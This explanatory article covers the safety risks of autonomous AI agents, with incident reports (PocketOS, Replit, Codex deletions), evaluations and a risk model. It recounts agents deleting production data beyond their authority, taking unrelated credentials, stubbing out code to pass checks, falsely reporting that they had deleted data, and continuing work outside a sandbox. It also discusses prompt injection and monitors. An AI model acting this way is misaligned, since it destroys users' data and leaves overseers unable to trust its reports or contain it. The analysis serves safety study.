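# Safety risks of autonomous AI agents with persistent memory, long tasks and freedom to act

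## What autonomous agents are and why they are given memory, time and freedom

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, running it through a tool and reading the result. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, while an agent asked to repair a program opens the files, edits them, runs the program and continues until the repair works or it gives up. As of late 2026, agents work for hours or days at a time, keep notes between sessions and run commands on real systems with few approvals. They complete projects that engineers had thought too expensive to start. They have also destroyed data and cheated on tests used to grade them, and much of that risk comes from the same memory, time and freedom that make them useful.

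### The agent loop

Suppose a shop's software miscalculates the total of an order whenever the customer uses a discount code. A developer tells an agent to fix the bug and get the tests to pass. The model's *context* is the text available to it when it chooses its next action. At the start, the context holds the developer's instruction, a list of tools and perhaps some notes about the project. The model's first action is a command to run the tests. Eleven pass and one fails because the program returns a total of 110 when the test expects 90.

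From here the agent goes round a loop of four steps.

1. Observe: the result of the last action comes back, in this case the failing test.
2. Update the context: the surrounding software adds that result to what the model can see.
3. Choose an action: the model reads the whole context and writes its next action, say, opening the file that computes totals.
4. Run it: the software carries out the action, which produces a new result.

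On the next turn, the context includes the file, which has a line that adds the discount instead of subtracting it. The model edits the line, runs the tests again, sees twelve passes and ends with a short report. Fixing a bug like this takes a handful of turns, and a large project takes many thousands. The loop handles every command the same way, so the step that runs the tests would also run a command that deletes the folder.

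This example has four parts. The model chooses the actions. The *scaffold*, which many sources call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its actions. The environment is everything those actions can reach, including files, programs, networks and accounts. The *grader* is the set of tests, scripts or judges that score the work, in this case the twelve tests. Distinguishing these parts helps identify the cause of a failure. A lost file, for example, might result from a bad choice by the model, a scaffold that dropped an instruction from the context, or an environment that gave the agent access it didn't need.

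A grader can also give a good score to an agent that hasn't fixed the problem. If the agent changed the failing test to expect 110, all twelve tests would pass, but the shop would still overcharge its customers. Getting a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

### Three freedoms

*Persistent memory* consists of notes, lessons, skills or settings that an agent stores and reuses in later sessions, so that it doesn't start each one from nothing. For example, the agent can record that the shop keeps prices in cents and have that fact in its context when next month's session begins. Errors in the notes carry over too. Memory is also the simplest way to create a *self-improving agent*, one that changes its own memory, skills, code, workflow or model weights (the numbers set by training) to do better later. Researchers use the term *misevolution* for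 cases where this process erodes an agent's safe behaviour.

Agents are also given time for *long-horizon tasks*, which take many steps, often hours or days, with little human input. The extra time mostly lets an agent keep trying new approaches when earlier ones fail. Since a context has a maximum size, long tasks usually need *compaction*, in which the scaffold replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Anything the summary omits is no longer in the model's context.

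The last is permission to act without approval. Some scaffolds pause before a sensitive command until a person approves it. An operator (the person or organisation that sets the task and decides what the agent may do) can switch off those pauses for some or all commands. The work then goes faster, but nobody reviews those commands just before they take effect.

### What people gain by granting them

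*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that gave agents memory, time and freedom. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its 535,496 lines of code were written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage computer memory by hand, and it had recurring memory leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of the mistakes that cause such bugs. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, estimated that porting the code to Rust would take three engineers about a year, with no other improvements in the meantime, and he would never have ordered a port on those terms. In May 2026 agents did it in 11 days under his supervision. They used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic also owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account comes from an interested party, but Bun's code is public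 and anyone can test it.

The preparation relied on stored notes. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and the model wrote the conclusions into a guide. Agents then made a table of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. The translating agents worked from both files, which let as many as 64 of them, each with its own context, follow the same conventions. One agent wrote the code, two others, which saw only the changes, looked for errors in it, and a fourth made the corrections.

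None of the code worked at first. At one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked on the failing tests, and within two days of the first full run the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The tests came from Bun's existing suite, which has over a million individual checks. Sumner accepted the port once the whole suite passed on every platform, with no tests deleted or skipped. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the port but no longer did), and the team has since fixed them all.

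The same project shows why operators stop approving each action. In the busiest hour, the agents saved changes to the shared code 695 times, more than eleven times a minute. No engineer could have read all those changes, let alone the commands in between. Sumner sampled the output instead, and when something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions rather than repairing the code by hand. This worked partly because the project had an unusually thorough grader.

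The other example comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement known at the time, a rescaled square grid, gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for a constant C, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better and that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction yields at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which few people had expected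 to be relevant to the question.

OpenAI had designed this model to work alone for very long periods, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explained two months later, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics. OpenAI did not report how long the model spent on the problem, so it is hard to tell how much persistence helped. The company also says that persistence gives such models "more opportunities to take unwanted actions".

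### How long a task agents can complete

The most widely cited measure of agents' reach comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

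p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, and h is the agent's *50% time horizon*. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

This kind of average hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

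*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest measurement, dated November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, as Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

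The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early in the year had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but the human completion times for most of them are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increases at different points on the scale are also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that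 difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is by how many hours it would take a person. Agents usually complete the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The time horizon doesn't limit how long an agent can run unsupervised, which its operator decides. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By that standard, much of the Bun port, which agents translated file by file, consisted of many short tasks.

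METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and mostly scored automatically. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the ones the companies observed. This suggests that an operator who expects a week of dependable work on a messy project will be disappointed, though it doesn't show that METR measured badly, because the kinds of task differ.

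### Mistakes, overreach and attacks

A *scope escape* is an action whose effects go beyond what the operator authorised. The same effect, such as a missing folder, can have different causes, and a fix for one may not work for another.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what a command will do or what the operator meant. About two minutes into the main translation of Bun, agents that shared a folder began interfering with each other's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Sumner prohibited the commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. Later, when told to get everything to compile, agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones. Sumner thought they had misread the instruction, and a stricter rule for the reviewing agents ended the behavior. It was still close to reward hacking, because the empty functions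 did satisfy the compiler. Clearer instructions, separate workspaces and backups prevent many such mistakes.

Knowing overreach differs from an honest mistake because the agent's context contains the limit and the agent exceeds it anyway to complete the task. "Knowing" here describes the record and implies nothing about inner experience. OpenAI reports a case in which a model stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around a security control. Repeating the instruction is a weak remedy for an agent that has already read it. Overreach calls for changes in training, limits that hold whatever the model chooses, and monitoring of whole sequences of actions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, groups its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. An honest mistake needs no motive, which is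 one reason to distinguish it from overreach.

In an outside attack, a third party plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows them as though they came from its operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Even an agent that understands its operator's wishes perfectly could be fooled if it cannot tell who wrote an instruction. Defences therefore limit which sources an agent may take instructions from and what it can access while handling untrusted material.

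Some protections help in all of these cases because they act on the environment. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions its present task needs. Both reduce the *boundary yield*, the chance that an out-of-scope attempt takes effect in the environment, but neither makes such attempts rarer. Making them rarer requires giving the agent an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished. In a *safe stop*, the agent ends or pauses the task by reporting a block or asking a person, without causing any out-of-scope effect. If the agent in the shop example found that it could reproduce the discount bug only with access to real customers' orders, a safe stop would be to tell the developer and wait.

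## How agents come to delete data

Permanent data loss usually takes more than one bad choice by an agent. In the best-documented incidents, the agent met an obstacle or began a cleanup, and it was wrong about what it was going to delete. It also had a credential or file path that gave it access to more than its task required. The command took effect immediately, without confirmation, and could also delete the backups. The obstacle and the wrong belief matter because of how the model chooses its actions, but operators and their suppliers can restrict credentials, require confirmation and protect backups without waiting for a better model.

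### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Crane gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X. Abdelwahab presents Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

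The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and could not continue. Stopping there would have been safe and taken Crane a minute. Although Crane had not asked it to delete anything, the agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.

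To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's account. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that it could also delete storage. The volume held the production database, the live one that PocketOS's customers depended on. A single request deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds. Railway stored its backups of the volume in the volume itself, so they disappeared from view too.

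Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, confirms the central facts. The request carried a valid token, and Railway's system ran it as it would have run the same request from an engineer's script. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, tied to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Neither describes an ordinary token limited to one type of operation, such as editing domains, which is what Crane had needed.

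Published accounts differ on the dates. Crane's post places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of April 23, which makes it April 24. He published the post on Saturday, April 25. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery of the data on Sunday, April 26. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows that announcement dated April 27, probably because of a time zone difference.

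Accounts of how much data was lost also differ depending on the day they describe. On Saturday, Crane believed that three months of reservations and new customer accounts were gone, because the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Railway then recovered all the customer's data, according to Abdelwahab. Crane, who had been publicly furious with Railway and had contacted lawyers, confirmed the recovery. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre.

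Three months of customer records were missing for about two days. Many reports mention a 30-hour outage, but that is roughly the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and by then he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again without those records. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them, so Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway's CEO, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane. It is unclear why that contact took two days. In his post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper soon after the deletion but also complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

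### The same conditions in other incidents

Data loss often starts with a cleanup task, because deleting things is part of the job and a destructive command looks normal even when its target is wrong. On July 10, 2026, the investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), the agent was doing a cleanup in a high-autonomy mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and a review sub-agent issued the command. Shumer stopped the deletion partway through. The details of what happened on his machine come from his own report.

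OpenAI did investigate. Willison (2026) reproduces the findings of Thibault Sottiaux, who described what the company had seen in "a handful of reports". Most often, the agent tried to make the system's name for the home directory point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux called this an honest mistake, and the label fits if his explanation is right, since the agent was trying to delete something disposable and was wrong about what the name referred to. The explanation doesn't obviously cover every complaint from that week. The AI Incident Database has a separate entry for a software engineer who reported losing a production database, not a home directory, during local testing.

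A human who shares the agent's wrong belief may not catch the error. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, described such a case in March 2026, and his account is the only source. He was setting up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources using a file that records which ones exist. His new laptop lacked that file, so Terraform began creating duplicates. Grigorev asked an agent, Claude Code, to remove them and gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent loaded the file, which listed the live course platform, and then used Terraform to delete everything the file listed. Grigorev had seen the proposed step and thought it reasonable. The deletion removed the database and its automatic backups. Amazon, the cloud provider, restored the data about a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

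These deletions were possible because the agents had too much access. At PocketOS, that access came from a stored token. In the cases that Sottiaux described, users had enabled full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review of risky commands. The Decoder reports that OpenAI said the deletions should not happen even in that mode, and that it was adding safeguards and steering users towards safer permission settings. The deletions resulted from both the model's mistake and the lack of a sandbox to contain it.

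Replit's agent, which builds software from plain-language requests, could reach the live database during development. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. The agent nevertheless deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently an instruction that the environment did not enforce. Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called it "unacceptable". Replit then separated development databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Unlike the home directory case, this looks like overreach, because the limit was explicit.

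Whether a deletion becomes a disaster depends largely on the backups and the kind of deletion they were designed for. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for the same data recovery PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the situations were very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, an event in Railway's own infrastructure that its safeguards cover, while a command inside the database had deleted this customer's data.

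In October 2026 the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of an entire television season. According to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* blamed an AI agent that Mastiff had allowed onto its server. Mia Lindqvist, programme director at the broadcaster TV4, denied that an agent had acted independently, blamed human error and said that the backup had not worked. Her statement does not rule out that AI was involved in some other way. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff had to edit the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere from November 22 to the following year. The incident is decent evidence about backups, but because the agent's role is disputed, it is poor evidence about agents.

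### What an agent's explanation is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed its errors and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called this a confession, but the agent's reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

A model writes each reply from its context. When Crane asked his question, the agent's context would have included the command, the result, the project's rules and an upset user asking what had gone wrong. An apology that matches the actions to the rules is likely in that context, whatever the reason for the original choice. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that models often produce text that appeases the user. The model also cannot rerun its decision to find out what would have changed it. A differently worded question might well have produced a different but equally fluent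 explanation.

In its reply, the agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before running the command, which could be checked against a log of its actions. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A log could confirm this only if the model had written down the guess before acting, and Crane's post quotes no such reasoning. The agent's confession is therefore almost the only evidence for this mistaken belief, which is central to the usual account of PocketOS. The belief is plausible because the agent was working in staging, but Railway's logs would look the same if the model had never considered which data the volume held.

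The confession may also overstate how clear the rules were. The rule that the agent quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, the version-control system where programmers store their code. Its wording does not cover deleting a cloud volume, although that is worse than anything on its list and a sensible engineer would apply the rule's purpose to it. The agent knowingly overreached if it had a plain prohibition in its context, but the deletion is closer to an honest mistake if it had only the narrower rule and a wrong belief about the volume. Searching an unrelated file for a credential is hard to excuse in either case. A statement from Cursor or Anthropic might have helped to settle the point, but Tom's Hardware had seen none.

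In the Replit case, Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent. Fortune reports that the agent told him a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. He said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

Agents also report deletions that have not happened. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler, Yen et al., 2026) describes a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents for failures. The agents had persistent memory, email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner emailed it a secret and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message remained on the mail provider's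 server, and the owner lost a working email setup.

The action was destructive and ineffective, and the agent's report hid the fact that it hadn't worked. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which agents said they had completed a task but the state of the system showed otherwise. For someone relying on an agent to remove personal data, a false report of deletion may do more harm than an accidental deletion, because nobody has a reason to look again. The researchers examined eleven cases under conditions they chose, so their study shows that such failures occur with ordinary tools but gives little evidence of how often. The practical lesson is to check the system itself, whether the agent claims success or admits fault.

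### OpenAI's destructive-action evaluation

Incidents show how deletions happen, but not how prone a particular model is to causing them. OpenAI has published a measure of one kind of this tendency since late 2025, starting with the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). A system card is a company's report on its safety tests of a new model.

OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. For example, if a developer fixes a typo in a file that an agent is rewriting, the agent may treat the change it didn't make as a fault and restore the earlier version, erasing the developer's work. An innocent request such as "clean the folder" can also erase a user's work if the agent cannot tell its own leftover files from the user's.

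To address this, OpenAI changed its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good outcomes. It added a simulated user that made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. To test whether this had helped, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A perfect score is 1.

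| Model | System card published | Avoidance score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | April 2026 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April 2026 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5, scored again | July 2026 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 |
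| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 |

The rise up to GPT-5.5 is real progress on this test, though training may not account for all of it. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the newer models to work without such cautious prompting so that they could be more autonomous. Some of the later decline may come from that change.

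Sol scored 0.83, which OpenAI describes as slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. This means Sol failed 17 times in every hundred, compared with 12 for GPT-5.5, or about 40% more often. The card does not give the number of test cases, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is chance. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44 on a combined measure of completing the task correctly and leaving the user's data intact, while Terra scored 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Even the best models therefore failed to do both on more than half of these deliberately difficult tasks.

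OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a harder test, which asks an agent to undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the simulated user's work alone. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the main evaluation, scored only 0.08 on this test for preserving the user's work. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.53 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.57. The main evaluation measures whether an agent avoids overwriting work during ordinary coding, which is evidently a different skill from working out who wrote what when the task is to remove things. Agents need the second skill for cleanup requests, and several of the real incidents began with a cleanup request.

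### Unrequested actions in newer models

The evaluation also barely tests whether an agent picks the right machine to clean up. The GPT-5.6 card shows this by including both the avoidance scores and a warning that the model goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5 does. OpenAI published the card on July 9, 2026, one day before Shumer reported losing his files.

One example in the card follows the same pattern as the public incidents. A user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent looked in one part of the system, didn't find machines with those names, and chose three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. In another case, a job could not read its files in the cloud,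 so the agent found credentials stored on one computer and copied them to another to get the job running again. The user had asked it to keep the job going but had not authorised it to move credentials.

OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. A model that reads instructions this way could take permission to delete three named machines as permission to delete any three. The virtual machine case is more serious than a misreading, because the agent had the authorised names in its context and could see that its targets had different ones. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase, and it found the effects stronger when the operator's instructions emphasised persistence.

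The warning is based on a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Researchers took records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions, removed the last turn and had each model write a new one. Another model simulated the results of the commands, so no real system was at risk. A monitor then graded each new turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly oppose, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. The card says that absolute rates stayed low and advises users to supervise the agent, particularly during long tasks.

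OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports fewer flags for serious overreach with Astra than with its predecessor, Sol, on 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at level 3 or above (about one task in 740) and Astra 34 times (about one in 1,600). These figures cover all serious overreach, not just deletion, and it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

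There are two reasons to be cautious about the improvement. First, a model may behave better when it suspects a test, and Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at level 3 than Sol. The second reason is harder to rule out, because the monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The monitor may therefore have missed some of Astra's overreach. But it would have to have missed a lot to account for a difference this large, so Astra is probably an improvement.

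The Astra card also reports tests more directly related to deletion. OpenAI placed the models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and project management software, and gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could still be completed safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and Astra in 0.0%. When OpenAI added a policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 0.0% for Sol and for both smaller GPT-5.6 models. The policy worked because the models followed it, whereas a confirmation step built into the storage service would also stop a model that ignored its instructions.

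### Why incident counts give no failure rate

None of the public incidents reveals how often agents delete data. Let N be the number of tasks that agents run in some period, p the chance that a task ends in a harmful deletion, and r the chance that such a deletion becomes public. The expected number of public reports is then

R = N × p × r

An incident database gives only a rough count of the harmful deletions that become public. Working out how often agents cause them also requires knowing what share becomes public and how many tasks agents ran. Suppose ten deletions become public in a month, and only one in ten ever does, so 100 took place. That is one harmful deletion per 10,000 tasks if agents ran a million tasks that month, but one per ten million if they ran a billion.

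Some deletions are also much more likely to be publicized than others. Crane and Lemkin are company founders and Shumer is a well-known investor, and all three described their cases on social media. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. An employee who loses a shared folder may tell only a manager, and a company that loses customer data has reasons to keep quiet. There is also some incentive to go public, because blaming an agent can be more comfortable than admitting that nobody had tested the backups.

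Comparisons between products have the same weakness, because a model with twice as many users should generate twice as many reports even if it is no more dangerous. A burst of complaints after a release, like the one in July 2026, could reflect a worse model, a sudden increase in use or the attention that the first complaint attracted. The GPT-5.6 card's simulation is better evidence that Sol overreached more than its predecessor, because it used the same tasks for both models.

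The entries can also be out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, although Crane and Railway agree that the data was recovered. Anyone adding up losses from such entries would wrongly count the PocketOS loss as permanent. They would also have to decide whether to include the Swedish television season, because the people involved dispute that an agent was responsible.

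Calculating how often agents delete data requires the total number of tasks they perform. The companies that run the models are in the best position to supply that number, since they can count tasks in each permission mode. OpenAI called the home directory deletions extremely rare, but The Decoder's report on the handful of cases doesn't give the total number of sessions. The rate for agents with full access and no sandbox matters most to a user, and it may be far higher than the average across all Codex users. The Astra card does include a total, reporting 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, but those tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the commands ran in a simulation where nobody could lose a file.

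## Why long tasks raise the risk of overstepping

Long tasks raise the risk of overstepping in two ways. First, they give an agent far more chances to do something its operator never authorised. A small chance of overstepping on each attempt adds up over hundreds of attempts, even if the agent behaves no worse at the end than at the beginning. Second, the agent can lose track of its limits partway through, often because the scaffold replaces earlier context with a summary that omits them. A failure rate per task doesn't account for task length, since it counts a five-minute fix and a three-day project equally.

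### How risk adds up over attempts

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models the first mechanism with a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live and what they die of. A patient who dies of heart disease can no longer die of cancer, so the two causes compete. Bouke treats the possible endings of an agent's task in the same way. The agent makes one attempt after another, and each attempt has some probability of ending the task:

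- s, that the agent completes the task within its limits
- g, that it makes a safe stop
- e, that it causes a scope escape
- d, that a monitor terminates the run

If none of these happens, the agent tries again until it reaches its limit of K attempts. An attempt can be a single command, a turn of the agent loop or a complete try at a solution, as long as the researcher uses one definition throughout.

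The probability of an escape is itself a product of two others:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope on a given attempt, and b is the boundary yield, the share of those tries that succeed. If an agent tries something out of scope on one attempt in 50, and half of those tries succeed, then e = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. When the environment blocks a try, the task continues and the agent may try something else. Halving a reduces e as much as halving b, so a better sandbox can compensate for an agent whose behaviour hasn't improved.

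The total risk is the chance of an escape on the first attempt, plus the chance of one on the second, and so on up to K. An escape on attempt t requires that none of the previous t − 1 attempts ended the task. If h = s + g + e + d is the chance that any given attempt ends it, the chance of an escape on exactly attempt t is e(1 − h)^(t − 1). Adding these up gives

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the task has ended in some way by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes.

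The table compares two agents on an impossible task with no monitor, so s and d are both zero, and e is set to 0.01. One agent never stops of its own accord, and the other has a 5% chance of stopping safely on each attempt.

| Attempts allowed (K) | Risk of escape with g = 0 | Risk of escape with g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 15.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 16.7% |

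Both agents are equally likely to overstep on any one attempt. For the first, an escape is the only way the task can end before the budget runs out, so the risk approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. For the second, five endings in six are safe stops, so the risk never exceeds one in six. A chance of finishing the task gives the same protection. With s = 0.05 and g = 0, the risk over 100 attempts is again about 17%. An impossible task removes that protection, so the risk then depends on whether the agent stops or somebody stops it. The agent carried on in 13 of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited.

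An operator can also turn the formula round and ask how many attempts to allow. For a tolerated risk ε, the largest acceptable budget is

K_max = ⌊ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If ε is at least e/h, the risk never exceeds the tolerance and no limit is necessary. In the example, an operator who accepts a 20% risk could allow 22 attempts to the agent that never stops and any number to the one that sometimes does. An operator who accepts only 5% would have to limit both agents to five attempts, because safe stops have little time to make a difference in so short a run. A greater readiness to stop therefore helps mostly on long tasks, while a strict tolerance requires reducing e itself.

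The risk also grows with the number of agents. If ten agents each have a 5% risk of escape and their runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Agents that run on the same model and share an environment with the same weakness probably aren't independent, in which case the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

These numbers all depend on the assumption of constant hazards, meaning that the four probabilities stay the same from the first attempt to the last. Real agents probably violate this assumption in both directions. An agent may learn from ten blocked attempts how to make an eleventh that works, or it may become more inclined to give up. An agent that knows how many attempts remain may also behave differently near the end, in which case a rate measured under one budget doesn't apply to another. Splitting e into a and b doesn't cleanly separate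 the agent from its environment either, because what an agent tries depends partly on what the environment has let it do so far. Bouke therefore presents K_max as a bound that holds only within the model.

There is also very little data to put into the formula. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found none that recorded everything needed to estimate the probabilities. The values 0.01 and 0.05 are illustrations, and nobody knows the right ones for any current agent. The model helps us see which changes matter and how risk scales with task length, but it can't yet predict how often a particular product will overstep.

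### OpenAI's long-running model

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent it had made less inclined to stop sometimes tried to continue its work outside its sandbox. The company was using the model, which had disproved Erdős's conjecture, internally on a limited scale and with monitoring. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a sandbox's limits, but this one often kept trying.

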